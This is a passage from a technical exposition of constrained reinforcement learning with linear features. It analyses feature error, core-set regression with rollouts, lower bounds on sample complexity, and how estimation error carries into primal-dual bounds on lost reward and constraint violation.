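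In *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs*, Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024) define a general condition based on this kind of smoothness. They call a problem strongly smooth of order ν if the reward and the probability density of each next state, as functions of the current state and action, have bounded derivatives up to order ν, and the derivatives of order ν change at a bounded rate. A theorem from approximation theory guarantees that polynomials of degree N can approximate such functions with error at most a constant times N^(−ν−1). Maran and colleagues apply this theorem to the reward and the transition density to show that every strongly smooth problem is approximately a linear MDP with polynomial features. By the bound above, ω shrinks at the same rate. The constant depends on ν, the number of variables and the size of the derivatives, and the transition density has large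 derivatives when there is little noise.

The number d of terms in a polynomial of degree N in k variables grows like N^k, so ω falls in proportion to d^(−(ν+1)/k). In four variables, going from degree 10 to degree 20 raises the number of terms from 1,001 to 10,626. This reduces the bound on ω by a factor of 16 for ν = 3, but only by a factor of 2 for ν = 0. Adding features therefore helps a great deal only when the order of smoothness is high compared with the number of variables. Maran and colleagues' guarantee that their polynomial-time algorithm learns holds only if ν + 1 is at least the total number of state and action variables.

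They also note that deterministic systems are not strongly smooth, even when the next state is a very smooth function of the current one, because all the probability for the next state is concentrated at a single point. For such systems they define weak smoothness, which requires only that the Bellman backup of a smooth function be smooth. The frozen position satisfies it at order 0. Weak smoothness gives approximate completeness with polynomial features, and an algorithm that learns from it, but it does not give a small ω. So in a deterministic system, smoothness supports the assumption about backups but not the one about all policies.

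When a system magnifies small differences, even a single policy's value function can be hard to approximate with small error. In a lower-bound example by Maran and colleagues, the learner's first two actions set a position, every later step multiplies it by a constant, and the reward depends only on the final position. With a constant of 2, two positions 0.001 apart are more than 1 apart after ten steps. In a similar discounted problem with γ = 0.9, the slope of the value function grows by a factor of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per step, or 357 over ten steps, and the number of cells needed along that variable grows with it.

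Even when ω is small, learning depends on which features are used to represent a given space of functions. Maran and colleagues ran the same algorithm with two sets of polynomial features of equal degree on two noisy simulated control tasks. One set contained ordinary powers and products of the variables, and the other contained Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal to each other. Both sets span the same functions and so have the same ω. The learner with Legendre features of degree 3 soon found a good policy, while the learner with ordinary polynomials made no significant progress in 500 episodes. Nearly parallel features can need large weights that cancel, which the bound B on the weights is meant to exclude. Raising the degree to 4 slowed learning with Legendre features but gave a higher final return in one of the two tasks.

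*Local Linearity* (Maran, Papini and colleagues, 2024) avoids high-degree polynomials by splitting the state-action space into regions and giving each region its own weights. With m features and n regions, this is equivalent to a global map with mn features, each of which equals an original feature in one region and is zero elsewhere. In the example with one variable, suppose that the slope of the value function also changes at a rate of at most 16. Ten regions with a straight line in each then need 20 features to achieve ω = 0.01, compared with 500 for constant cells. However, the paper's condition concerns backups, so the improvement applies to ω only where the values of all policies are smooth.

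The arguments from linear transitions and from smooth transitions overlap. Maran and colleagues show in their paper on smooth MDPs that a linear MDP is strongly smooth if its features are smooth, and a strongly smooth problem is nearly a linear MDP. Both arguments work because the distribution of the next state varies in only a limited number of ways as the current state and action change, so the details of a policy average out in the action values.

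### Features learned from data

A designer who cannot derive features can train a neural network and use the outputs of its last hidden layer as φ. If the network learns to predict the values of a single policy, its features are not guaranteed to fit the values of another. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, set a target much closer to realizability. They seek the features that minimise the worst error of a linear fit to the state values, across all stationary policies.

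Bellemare and colleagues showed that, when choosing features to minimise the worst-case error of a linear fit, it is enough to consider adversarial value functions. Each of these is the value function of a policy that maximises a weighted sum of state values, where the weights can be positive or negative. Such a policy favours high values in states with positive weights and low values in states with negative weights. These functions are sufficient because the squared error of a linear fit is a convex function of the values being fitted, so its maximum lies at an extreme point of the set of possible values. A large problem still has too many adversarial value functions to enumerate, and training on a sample of them replaces the worst case with an average, as Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge.

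A small average error is weak evidence that ω is small. In the sensor problem, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 over all two billion pairs still allows about 2,000 pairs, or one in a million, to have an error of 10, the full range of values. The policies that matter may also differ from those in the sample. In a primal-dual algorithm, the multiplier changes from round to round, so a feature map trained on policies that mostly seek reward may fit badly once a high multiplier gives the constraints more weight. If the network keeps training during the run, φ also changes, but the theorems assume it is fixed.

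In a problem small enough to tabulate, one can calculate a limit on how well any learned feature map could do. The action values of many policies form the columns of a matrix. The leading d singular vectors of this matrix are the d features that minimize the mean squared error, and the remaining singular values give that error exactly. The largest error is at least the root-mean-square error, which is therefore a lower bound on ω for every map of length d. For the frozen position with S possible positions and all deterministic policies weighted equally, the root-mean-square error is at least 4.5√(1 − d/S). With half as many features as positions, the error is at least about 3.2 under any training method, because the limit comes from the decision problem.

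### Constraint values

In their paper on smooth MDPs, Maran and colleagues consider it fair to assume a smooth reward, since people usually design the reward and can make it smooth. But designers tend to make constraint signals non-smooth. The most direct way to encode "stay out of this area" is a signal that equals 1 outside the area and 0 inside. Jain and colleagues use two such signals in Cartpole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. One is 0 when the cart is in any of four bands, each 0.2 wide, and the other is 1 only while the pole leans by less than 4 degrees.

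If the true constraint value jumps by J at the boundary of the forbidden area and the features are continuous there, ω is at least J/2. Every weighted sum of the features is also continuous, so even the best fit must miss by at least J/2 on one side of the boundary. Higher-degree polynomials reduce the average error by narrowing the strip where the fit is poor, but the largest error stays at J/2 or above. If the robot loses one point of constraint signal on entering the area and nothing afterwards, J is 1 and ω is at least 0.5. If the area is a pit from which the robot never returns, J can be as high as 10, and in that case no continuous features give a smaller ω than a single constant.

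If the transitions are linear in φ, the expected constraint value of the next state is also linear in φ, however abrupt the constraint signal is, by the same derivation as for the reward. Only the immediate signal c(s,a) may not be linear in φ. The designer normally wrote c, so they can add it to the feature map, which takes at most one extra dimension. This also works approximately when the transitions are strongly smooth, because averaging over the next state blurs every later crossing of the constraint boundary.

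In a deterministic system, each later crossing adds its own jump to the constraint total. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it passes a ledge and 0 from then on, and a policy moves it 0.1 closer at each step. With γ = 0.9, its constraint total is 1 if it starts within 0.1 of the ledge, 1.9 if it starts between 0.1 and 0.2 away, and 2.71 in the next interval. The extra feature c reproduces only the jump at the ledge. A policy that moves the robot 0.07 per step has its other jumps at different distances, so a designer cannot simply add a feature for each jump. The standard Cartpole simulator is deterministic once an episode has begun, so the two constraint signals of Jain and colleagues fall into this harder case.

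Designers can also soften the signal, for example by letting it rise gradually from 0 at the boundary to 1 some distance outside, so that it never exceeds the original signal. A policy that reaches the threshold with the softened signal then also reaches it with the original one. However, softening reduces the Slater constant ζ, and a wider slope reduces it more, though it is easier to fit. With γ = 0.9, if softening lowers the best constraint total by 0.5, ζ falls from 2 to 1.5 and the bound on the optimal multiplier rises from 5 to 6.7.

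If the reward needs 16 features for speed and progress and the constraint needs another 16 for distances to obstacles, the combined map has d = 32, and the learner needs more data and amplifies ω more. The learner does not always have to combine them, because the general bound of Jain and colleagues requires only accurate estimates of both action values, however the learner represents them. It could fit each value with its own 16 features, provided that it collects data from pairs that cover both feature spaces.

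### Testing a claimed error

Jain and colleagues do not report ω for any of their experiments. They build features by tile coding, which lays one or more grids over the state space and gives each tile its own feature. Their smallest problem, a five-by-five grid with four actions, has 100 state-action pairs, represented by 40, 56 or 80 features. Some pairs must therefore share features, and a positive ω is likely because a policy can head for the reward from one cell and avoid it from another. Checking every policy would be impractical even here, because the grid has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies.

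For any single policy, a tester can look for evidence against a claimed ω using rollouts, which are simulated runs from a chosen state-action pair. The average return over many rollouts estimates the true action value at that pair. A large gap between this average and the learner's prediction could come from badly estimated weights, so the tester uses a linear program to find the weights that minimize the largest gap over a set of pairs. If this minimized gap is g, and every average is within e of the true value, then ω is at least g − e.

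The set must contain pairs with linearly dependent features, or the weights will fit all the averages exactly. Two pairs can be enough, as with a₁ and a₂ in the three-state example with the safety signal.

Checking a claim of small error takes many rollouts. With returns between 0 and 10, estimating one action value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million independent rollouts by Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the least favourable distribution of returns. If the returns have a standard deviation of 1.15, like those of the coin-tossing policy, about 50,000 are enough. Large errors are easier to detect. An accuracy of 0.1 is enough to expose an error of 0.5 at the edge of a forbidden area, and takes only about 18,000 rollouts per state-action pair, even by Hoeffding's inequality. However, the tester must choose pairs on both sides of the edge, and random sampling could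 easily miss them.

Tests of this kind cannot confirm the assumption. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 random pairs in the sensor problem and finds that one weight vector, chosen beforehand, fits them all. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of all pairs then have a larger error. But there are two billion pairs, so more than six million could still have a larger error, and a single one is enough to raise ω. The test also covers only one policy. Another policy has different action values, and there may be no weights that fit them, as happened with the stripes.

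Showing that ω is small for all policies at once requires examining the transitions. The bound ω ≤ ξ_r + γξ_P/(1−γ) does not depend on the policy, so anyone who knows a simulator's transition probabilities and can bound the two errors over all state-action pairs obtains a guarantee for every policy. Without that knowledge, a weaker check is to test each policy the algorithm produces, since the general bound of Jain and colleagues needs accurate estimates only for those policies. This check can stop a run when the features no longer fit, but it cannot show in advance that they will keep fitting.

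## From feature error to error in estimated action values

A small ω means that every policy has weights that approximate its action values closely, but the learner still has to find them from data that contain both random noise and the feature error. The estimation error ε̃ is the largest gap, over all state-action pairs, between a policy's true action values and the values the learner computes. With a generative model, a learner can keep ε̃ to about ω(1 + √d), plus a sampling term that shrinks as it collects more data. For d = 16 and ω = 0.01, the first term is 0.05, and more data cannot reduce it. The factor √d appears because the learner measures values at a few pairs and extrapolates to all the others.

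### From rollouts to predictions

Jain and colleagues analyse the following procedure for estimating the action values of a fixed policy π. Here, z is a state-action pair.

1. Choose a core set C of pairs and give each pair z in it a share ρ(z), so that the shares add up to 1.
2. From each z in C, run m rollouts that start with that pair and follow π afterwards. Let q(z) be the average discounted reward over the m rollouts.
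3. Find the weights θ̂ that minimise Σ ρ(z)(⟨θ, φ(z)⟩ − q(z))², where the sum runs over the core set.
4. Predict Q̂(s,a) = ⟨θ̂, φ(s,a)⟩ at every pair.

The same rollouts also give constraint totals, so a second regression on the same core set estimates the constraint values. Each rollout must be cut off at some point, but with γ = 0.9 the steps after the first 88 add less than 0.001 to the total.

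To bound the error, define the d×d matrix G = Σ ρ(z)φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ, which records how strongly the core set covers each direction of the feature space. If the core features span the space, the regression has the solution

θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(z)q(z)φ(z).

Let θ* be weights that fit the true values of π within ω everywhere. At a core pair, q(z) differs from ⟨θ*, φ(z)⟩ by some amount e(z), which contains a feature error of at most ω and a sampling error of at most σ. Substituting q(z) = ⟨θ*, φ(z)⟩ + e(z) into the solution gives θ̂ − θ* = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(z)e(z)φ(z). At an arbitrary pair (s,a), the errors in the core set therefore shift the prediction by

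Σ ρ(z)e(z)⟨φ(s,a), G⁻¹φ(z)⟩.

If every e(z) has the least favourable sign, the shift is at most (ω + σ)κ(s,a), where κ(s,a) = Σ ρ(z)|⟨φ(s,a), G⁻¹φ(z)⟩|. An average of absolute values never exceeds the root of the average square, and here that root simplifies:

κ(s,a) ≤ √(Σ ρ(z)⟨φ(s,a), G⁻¹φ(z)⟩²) = √⟨φ(s,a), G⁻¹φ(s,a)⟩.

The right-hand side is the feature norm of the pair, N(s,a). Since ⟨θ*, φ(s,a)⟩ may itself miss the true value by ω, the total error is

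|Q̂(s,a) − Q^π(s,a)| ≤ ω + (ω + σ)N(s,a) = ω(1 + N(s,a)) + σN(s,a).

So ω contributes to the error once, unmultiplied, at the pair where the learner makes its prediction. It also distorts the data at the core pairs, and the regression multiplies that distortion by up to N(s,a).

For the sampling error, Jain and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality at each core pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the averages are accurate to within

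σ = (1/(1−γ))·√(log(2|C|/δ)/(2m)).

They state the result for any core set, with a pseudoinverse in place of G⁻¹, but it holds only for pairs whose features lie in the span of the core features. If a pair's features were perpendicular to all the core features, its feature norm would be zero and the result would incorrectly bound its error by ω, even though the regression data contain no information about its value.

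### Choosing the core set

The feature norm depends only on the features, the core set and the shares, so the learner can compute it before running any rollouts. Suppose the features are (1, x) with x between −1 and 1, so that the regression fits a straight line. If the core set consists of x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, an error of −ω at one point and +ω at the other tilts the line, producing an error of 10ω at x = 1. The feature norm at x = 1 is √101, or about 10.05. If the core set instead consists of x = −1 and x = 1, errors of the same size put the line off by at most ω across the whole range, and the feature norm is at most √2.

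Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, for any finite set of feature vectors that spans d dimensions, the best core set and shares make the largest norm exactly √d. The largest norm cannot be smaller, because the average of N(z)² over the core set, weighted by the shares, is the trace of G⁻¹G, which is d. The shares that maximise the determinant of G achieve this value. Moving a small share to a pair z changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate N(z)² − d. At the maximum, no such move can increase the determinant, so no pair has a squared norm above d. The core features then lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid that is centred at the origin and contains all the features.

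The theorem also guarantees that an optimal core set needs at most d(d+1)/2 pairs, however many pairs the problem has. Together with the error bound, this gives

ε̃ ≤ ω(1 + √d) + (√d/(1−γ))·√(log(d(d+1)/δ)/(2m)).

In the running example, the core set has at most 136 pairs and the first term is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. A learner can use fewer pairs if a larger norm is allowed. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses a design with at most 4d log log d + 16 pairs and a squared norm of at most 2d. For d = 16, this gives at most 81 pairs and a first term of about 0.067.

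Finding such a core set can take more computation than using it. Lattimore and colleagues cite an algorithm that takes roughly kd² steps for k feature vectors. For the sensor problem, with two billion pairs and d = 62, that is about eight trillion steps, and each additional sensor more than doubles the number. Yin, Hao and colleagues consider this impractical for large problems and instead grow the core set during planning (*Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, 2022).

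Jain and colleagues assume in their theorems that the core set is given. In practice they build it greedily, repeatedly adding the pair with the largest norm until that norm falls below a tolerance. On their five-by-five grid this gave results similar to sampling every pair and took much less work, but they have no guarantee on the size of the core set. The tolerance also has to be chosen with care, because the greedy method computes the norm from the sum of φφᵀ over the chosen pairs, while the error bound uses the average. With 100 equally weighted pairs, the norm in the error bound is at least ten times as large as the one the greedy method checks.

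### How many rollouts the bound requires

Suppose the sampling term must be no larger than the feature term, 0.05, with δ = 0.05. Since √d/(1−γ) is 40, the sampling term is 40√(log(272/0.05)/(2m)), which equals 0.05 when m is about 2.75 million. Jain and colleagues have 2d(d+1) inside the logarithm, which raises the figure to 2.97 million. The bound therefore requires about 3 million rollouts per pair, or up to 400 million for the whole core set, to guarantee ε̃ ≤ 0.1.

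These rollouts cover one policy and one signal. For all 2,000 fits across 1,000 policies to succeed together, still with probability 95%, an algorithm needs about 5.2 million rollouts per pair for each policy. The increase is modest because the number of rollouts per pair grows only logarithmically with the number of fits, but the learner must repeat the rollouts whenever the policy changes.

Much of the cost comes from a pessimistic step in the proof, which treats the sampling errors at the core pairs as if they could all have the worst possible sign. In fact they are independent and partly cancel. Lattimore and colleagues exploit this in their algorithm for bandits, which are problems with a single state where the learner repeatedly picks an action and sees a noisy reward. They distribute the samples over the core set in proportion to the shares and bound the noise in each prediction directly.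 For returns between 0 and 10 and M rollouts in total, the same calculation gives a noise of at most

5√(2d·log(2/δ′)/M)

at any one pair, with probability 1 − δ′. If the running example has two billion pairs, setting δ′ to 0.05 divided by two billion covers them all. About 8 million rollouts in total then suffice, instead of 400 million.

Feature errors do not cancel in this way, because they are the same in every rollout from a given pair and can all have the signs that make the resulting error largest. The bound stays at ω(1 + √d) however many rollouts the learner runs.

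### Whether the factor √d is real

Ordinary regression has no such factor. For comparison, Lattimore and colleagues consider a learner that trains on n random pairs and is tested on pairs from the same distribution. Under mild conditions, the mean squared error is then of order d/n + ω², so with enough data the typical error is of order ω. The fit may be much worse at a few pairs, but these hardly affect the average. Such errors matter more in reinforcement learning, because the learner picks the actions with the highest estimates, and an estimate may be high because it is wrong.

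The error of 0.05 in the running example can occur. Suppose the features include unit vectors in every direction of 16-dimensional space, and the core set consists of 16 perpendicular ones with equal shares. The feature norm is then 4 everywhere. If the feature error is +ω at each core pair, the fitted function exceeds the best linear function by ω along each of the 16 axes. In the diagonal direction, where every coordinate is 1/4, it exceeds it by 16 × ω/4 = 4ω. If the true value there is ω below the best linear function, the prediction is off by 5ω.

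A cleverer method than least squares would not help with the same 16 measurements. Lattimore and colleagues show this with a ratio R, which measures how much larger in magnitude a linear function can be over all pairs than on the queried pairs. Suppose every query returns 0. The linear part of the true values could be as large as ω on the queried pairs, with the feature error cancelling it exactly. It could then be as large as Rω at some other pair, where the feature error could add another ω. The true value there could be (1 + R)ω or −(1 + R)ω, because reversing the sign of all the true values gives the same data. Any estimate must therefore be wrong by at least (1 + R)ω in one of the two cases. With 16 queries in this example, R is at least 4 for every choice of pairs. In general, Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with the best choice of a given number of noise-free queries, a learner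 can achieve an error just above (1 + 2R)ω, and no learner can guarantee an error below (1 + R)ω.

Additional queries can reduce R, but in high dimensions, reducing it substantially may take an enormous number of them. For example, in a search problem where one of k actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, a learner with no further information needs (k + 1)/2 tries on average to find the rewarded action. Each action i can be given a unit feature vector φ(i), chosen so that the inner product of any two different vectors has absolute value at most ω. Such vectors exist whenever d ≥ 8 log(k)/ω². If action i is the rewarded one, the weights θ = φ(i) predict exactly 1 for it and a value within ω of 0 for every other action. The same features therefore have error at most ω whichever action is rewarded, and an unsuccessful try rules out only the action tried. With ω = 0.1 and a million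 actions, 11,053 features are enough to fit every version of the problem to within 0.1, but the learner still needs about half a million tries on average.

By rescaling the rewards, Lattimore and colleagues derive a bound for any permitted loss α greater than ω. For suitable features with a large enough number of actions, a learner that always finds an action within α of the best needs at least

½·exp(((d − 1)/8)·(ω/α)²)

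queries in expectation. With d = 10,001, a permitted loss of 5ω requires more than 10²¹ queries. A learner that accepts a loss of 285ω, a little over 2ω(1 + √(2d)), needs fewer than 90,000. The factor √d thus marks, up to constants and logarithms, where the problem changes from infeasible to easy.

This result is informative only for large d. For d = 16, the formula never exceeds 3.3 queries, so it does not rule out getting well below 5ω by measuring more pairs than the core set contains.

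### The lower bound for sequential problems

The search argument goes back to Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), who built it into a problem with many steps in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* The states form a binary tree with H levels, the two actions lead to different branches, and a single state on the last level gives a reward of 1. The features again come from nearly perpendicular unit vectors.

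The construction satisfies linear realizability for all policies. At each level, only one state-action pair leads towards the reward. Under any policy, the value of that pair is the probability p of then making all the remaining turns correctly, and the value of every other pair at that level is zero. Weights equal to p times the features of the one useful pair therefore fit the whole level to within the permitted error. (Each level has its own weight vector.)

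Du and colleagues conclude that there is a family of such problems, with two actions and total reward between 0 and 1, in which any algorithm that comes within 1/2 of the best value with probability 0.9 needs at least on the order of

min{|S|, 2^H, exp(dω²/16)}

trajectories, where |S| is the number of states. The number is exponential in H once ω reaches the order of √(H/d). It holds even if the learner knows all the transitions and can start from any state, so the difficulty does not come from exploration in the usual sense. Random unit vectors work as features for the construction, which led Du and colleagues to remark that almost all feature maps make some version of the tree hard. When the linear fit is exact, by contrast, a learner with a generative model needs only polynomially many samples.

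The running example is far from these conditions. Its ω is a thousandth of the range of values, so dω²/16 is about one millionth on the scale that Du and colleagues use. For a tree with ten levels, roughly equivalent to γ = 0.9, the exponential term would match 2^H only with more than 100 million features. The theorem also concerns a learner that may lose half of the attainable reward, whereas a loss of ten or twenty times ω would be small in the running example.

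Two replies appeared in the same year: the paper by Lattimore and colleagues, and a note by Van Roy and Dong on the lower bounds. According to Lattimore and colleagues, the note proves a variant of their positive result and connects the question to the eluder dimension, which measures, roughly, how many queries in a row can have answers that the previous ones do not predict. In a later version of their paper, Du and colleagues credit both replies with extending the lower bound to bandits and with upper bounds showing that its dependence on ω and d is tight. The disagreement was therefore about how small a loss to aim for, since a few queries are enough for a loss of order ω√d but not always for one of order ω.

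The horizon also matters in sequential problems. In their 2022 paper on planning with local access, Weisz and colleagues proved that a planner that guarantees a loss of at most α may need

exp(Ω(dω²/(α²(1−γ)²)))

simulator calls in expectation, even if it can query any pair. The exponent is small only if α is at least of order ω√d/(1−γ), which their own algorithm achieves up to logarithmic factors. The result applies for d ≥ 3, γ ≥ 7/12, a success probability of at least 0.92 and α below 0.05γ/((1−γ)(1+γ)²), which is about 0.125 for γ = 0.9. It rules out a general method that avoids √d for all feature maps, but particular feature maps can behave much better.

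### State aggregation

The simplest such case is state aggregation, which gives each of d cells its own feature. A core set with one pair per cell and equal shares is optimal, and every feature norm is √d. With 16 cells and ω = 0.01, the general bound is again 0.05.

The regression, however, estimates each cell separately, copying the value measured at its core pair to every other pair in the cell. Some constant lies within ω of every true value in the cell, so any two of those values differ by at most 2ω. Without noise, the prediction is therefore off by at most 2ω = 0.02, regardless of the number of cells. The ratio R is 1 here, so no method that queries one pair per cell can guarantee an error below 2ω.

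The proof loses a factor of √d here when it replaces κ(s,a) with the feature norm. For each pair, only the core pair in its cell contributes to κ. That core pair has share 1/d and inner product d, so κ = 1. The feature norm is the root-mean-square of the same inner products, which is √(d²/d) = √d because squaring gives extra weight to the single large term.

Aggregation also needs less data because sampling errors no longer spread between cells. For a sampling error of 0.05 with δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 129,000 rollouts per cell, or 2.1 million in all. Together with the feature error, this guarantees ε̃ ≤ 0.07.

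Polynomials in one variable fall between aggregation and the worst case. If the learner samples at the d Chebyshev points, which crowd towards the ends of the interval, the largest κ grows only logarithmically with d. It is about 2.7 for d = 16 and 3.9 for d = 100, compared with √d = 4 and 10. A designer who has chosen a core set can compute κ for the features and use (1 + κ)ω in place of (1 + √d)ω, but finding the largest κ still requires checking every pair or having a formula for the features.

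### More features or less amplification

Adding features never increases ω, but it raises √d. Going from 16 to 64 features raises the factor 1 + √d from 5 to 9. If ω is 0.01 with 16 features, the general bound decreases only if ω falls below about 0.0056 with 64.

For cells of width h in k dimensions and values with a limited slope, ω is proportional to h and d to h^(−k), so

ω√d is proportional to h·h^(−k/2) = h^(1−k/2).

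Halving the width of the cells reduces the product by about 30% when k = 1, has no effect when k = 2, and doubles the product when k = 4, because ω halves while √d quadruples. The general bound therefore improves with finer cells only when k is below 2. For smoother value functions, polynomials reduce ω in proportion to d^(−(ν+1)/k), so adding features improves the bound when ν + 1 exceeds k/2.

The conclusion that refining cells does harm in four dimensions is an artefact of the bound ω(1 + √d). Without noise, the true error is at most 2ω, so halving the cell width always halves this guarantee. The warning is justified for features that resemble the nearly perpendicular vectors in the search problem. A designer who compares two feature maps by this bound alone may reject the better one.

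The bound also allows a comparison between one combined map for reward and constraint, with d = 32, and two maps with 16 features each. If ω = 0.01 in both cases, the feature part of ε̃ is at most 0.067 for the combined map, whose core set may need 528 pairs. For two separate regressions, the feature part is at most 0.05, and they need at most 272 pairs in total.

Additional features require more data even where κ stays at 1. In the earlier example of a value function on the interval from 0 to 1 with slope at most 10, d cells give an error of 2ω = 10/d before noise. With 10 million rollouts divided among the cells and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed error bound is about 0.16 for 100 cells, 0.145 for 200 and 0.18 for 500. Beyond about 200 cells, the noise from having fewer rollouts in each cell outweighs the better fit. A different sampling scheme cannot remove the dependence on d in general. Weisz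 and colleagues prove that, even with ω = 0, a planner may need on the order of d²/(α²(1−γ)³) simulator calls to come within α of the best value.

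## From estimation error to lost reward and broken constraints

In the running example, the learner estimates every action value to within ε̃ = 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 10. A primal-dual algorithm uses such estimates in every round to update the policy and the multiplier, and the policy it returns can lose far more than 0.05. Jain and colleagues proved a bound that applies to any algorithm of this kind. With one step of the proof corrected, the bound multiplies ε̃ by 230 for the reward, giving 11.5, and by 46 for the constraint, giving 2.3, and running more rounds does not reduce either number.

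### Updating the policy and the multiplier

Round t begins with a policy π_t and a multiplier λ_t. The learner estimates the action values of π_t for the reward and the constraint, and then shifts probability towards actions with a high combined value:

π_(t+1)(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) · exp(η₁(Q̂_r(s,a) + λ_t Q̂_c(s,a))).

Averaging Q̂_c over the policy's actions in the start state gives an estimate V̂_c of the constraint total. The learner moves the multiplier against the surplus and, if the result falls outside the interval [0, U], replaces it with the nearer endpoint:

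λ_(t+1) = proj_[0,U](λ_t − η₂(V̂_c − b)).

In the one-state example from the beginning, the risky action's combined value exceeds the safe action's by 1 − λ under every policy. With λ = 0 and η₁ = 0.5, one update raises the probability of the risky action from 0.5 to 0.62. This probability rises while λ is below 1 and falls while λ is above 1, so the policy and the multiplier tend to circle around their best values, p = 1/2 and λ = 1. The last policy may therefore be poor. The guarantees apply to the average value over all T rounds, which is the value of the mixture policy.

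The softmax step is one way to update the policy, but Liu and colleagues designed a primal-dual framework that can use any solver for unconstrained problems for this update.

### A biased constraint value shifts the threshold

Suppose V̂_c always exceeds the true constraint total by β. The surplus in the multiplier update is then V_c + β − b, the same as for a learner with perfect estimates and the threshold b − β. In the one-state example with b = 5 and β = 0.05, the mixture ends up with a constraint total of about 4.95 and a reward of 5.05. With β = −0.05, the constraint total is about 5.05 and the reward is 4.95. The reward changes by λ*β, so a bias of ±0.05 would change it by ±0.25 in a problem where λ* = 5.

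A learner can check the constraint after the run. It averages V̂_c over the rounds, and the true constraint total of the mixture lies within ε̃ of that average. If the multiplier never hits its upper limit, the average is also close to the threshold or above it, because each estimated shortfall raises λ by η₂ times its size. The estimated shortfalls, net of surpluses, then add up to at most U/η₂. With the step size η₂ = U(1−γ)/√T, the mixture misses the threshold by at most

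ε̃ + 1/((1−γ)√T),

or 0.06 after a million rounds. The learner has no similar check on its loss of reward, since it does not know the optimal reward V_r*.

The multiplier λ can hit its limit U when estimation errors make a safe action look no safer than a risky one. Suppose a single state has a risky action with reward 1 and constraint signal 0.5, and a safe action with reward 0 and constraint signal 0.6. The threshold is 5.5. Errors of ε̃ = 0.05 are enough to give both actions the same estimated constraint value. No value of λ then makes the safe action preferable, so the learner settles on the risky one. Its constraint total is 5, which falls short of the threshold by 10ε̃, and λ climbs to U and stays there. The estimated total, 5.05, is also below the threshold, so the estimates still reveal the violation.

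### The regret decomposition

Jain and colleagues bound two quantities. The average optimality gap, OG, is the average over rounds of V_r* − V_r^(π_t). The average constraint violation, CV, is the average of b − V_c^(π_t), or zero if that average is negative. Their proof compares each π_t with the best feasible policy π* through an identity that holds for any reward signal:

V^(π*) − V^(π_t) = (1/(1−γ)) · E_s[Σ_a (π*(a|s) − π_t(a|s)) · Q^(π_t)(s,a)].

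Here s follows the discounted distribution of the states that π* visits. The identity holds because we can replace π_t with π* one step at a time, starting from the first step, and each replacement changes the expected total by the advantage of π*'s action in the state reached. In the one-state example, suppose that π* is the half-and-half policy and π_t always plays safe. Under π_t the reward values of the risky and safe actions are 1 and 0, so the identity gives 10 × 0.5 = 5, the true difference in reward.

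Jain and colleagues apply the identity to the combined reward r + λ_t c and replace the true action values with the estimates. Summed over rounds, the part with the estimates is the primal regret R^p, the amount by which π* would have beaten the learner's policies on the estimated combined values. The remainder comes from estimation error. Each combined estimate is off by at most (1 + U)ε̃, and this error can count twice because the estimates may be too low for the actions of π* and too high for those of π_t. The remainder is therefore at most 2(1 + U)ε̃/(1−γ) per round.

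Jain and colleagues omit the factor of 2, and the theorem fails without it. Consider a problem with one state and two actions, with rewards 0.6 and 0.5, that both satisfy the constraint. If the learner always plays the second action, the true action values are 5.1 and 5, and errors of 0.05 can make both estimates 5.05. The learner then has no reason to switch and loses 1 in total reward. Because the constraint never binds, λ* = 0 and the theorem allows U = 0.5, but the printed bound for that U is 0.775, which is less than the loss. Jain and colleagues choose a U that is never below 2, where this example does not contradict the bound, but the proof has the same gap. Tian and colleagues include the factor of 2 at the corresponding step of their analysis.

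An error that is the same for all actions in a state cancels in this comparison. It also does not affect the softmax update, because adding a constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only differences between the errors of actions in the same state affect the policy, whereas a common error in the constraint values shifts the threshold.

The multipliers have a regret of their own. For any fixed λ, the dual regret is

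R^d(λ) = Σ_t (λ_t − λ)(V̂_c^(π_t) − b).

It is small when the sequence λ_t does nearly as well as the fixed λ at penalising shortfalls without rewarding surpluses. To bound the loss of reward, take λ = 0. Since π* meets the threshold, a policy π_t that exceeds the constraint total of π* by some amount exceeds b by at least as much. The credit λ_t that π_t receives for this surplus averages at most R^d(0)/T + Uε̃, where Uε̃ covers the bias in V̂_c. Adding the two parts gives

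OG ≤ [R^p/(1−γ) + R^d(0)]/T + ε̃·G, with G = 2(1+U)/(1−γ) + U.

In the published theorem, g(U) = (1+U)/(1−γ) + U takes the place of G.

For the constraint, suppose the mixture misses the threshold and take λ = U. The same steps give

OG + U·CV ≤ [R^p/(1−γ) + R^d(U)]/T + ε̃·G.

It would be wrong to drop OG and divide by U, because OG can be negative. A policy that violates the constraint may earn more than V_r*. But λ* is the rate at which reward can be bought by lowering the threshold, so a violation of CV buys at most λ*·CV. Hence OG ≥ −λ*·CV, and

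CV ≤ ([R^p/(1−γ) + R^d(U)]/T + ε̃·G)/(U − λ*).

If U were equal to λ*, the reward gained from a violation could cancel its penalty, and the left-hand side could stay at zero however large the violation. U, the largest multiplier the algorithm can use, must therefore exceed the optimal multiplier λ*, and the bound improves as U − λ* grows.

### The running example

With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the optimal multiplier is at most 5 and U is 10. The error factor G is 220 + 10 = 230, so ε̃ = 0.05 contributes 11.5 to the reward bound. No policy can lose more than 10 in reward, so the reward bound is vacuous. The contribution to the constraint bound is at most 11.5/5 = 2.3. With the published factor of 120, the contributions to the reward and constraint bounds are 6.0 and at most 1.2.

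The regret terms do vanish with more rounds. For the softmax and multiplier updates with suitable step sizes, Jain and colleagues take from the theory of online learning

R^p ≤ ((1+U)/(1−γ))·√(2T·log A) and R^d ≤ (U/(1−γ))·√T.

For two actions, the regret part of the reward bound is then about 1,395/√T, which falls to 1 after 1.9 million rounds. The regret part of the constraint bound is a fifth as large.

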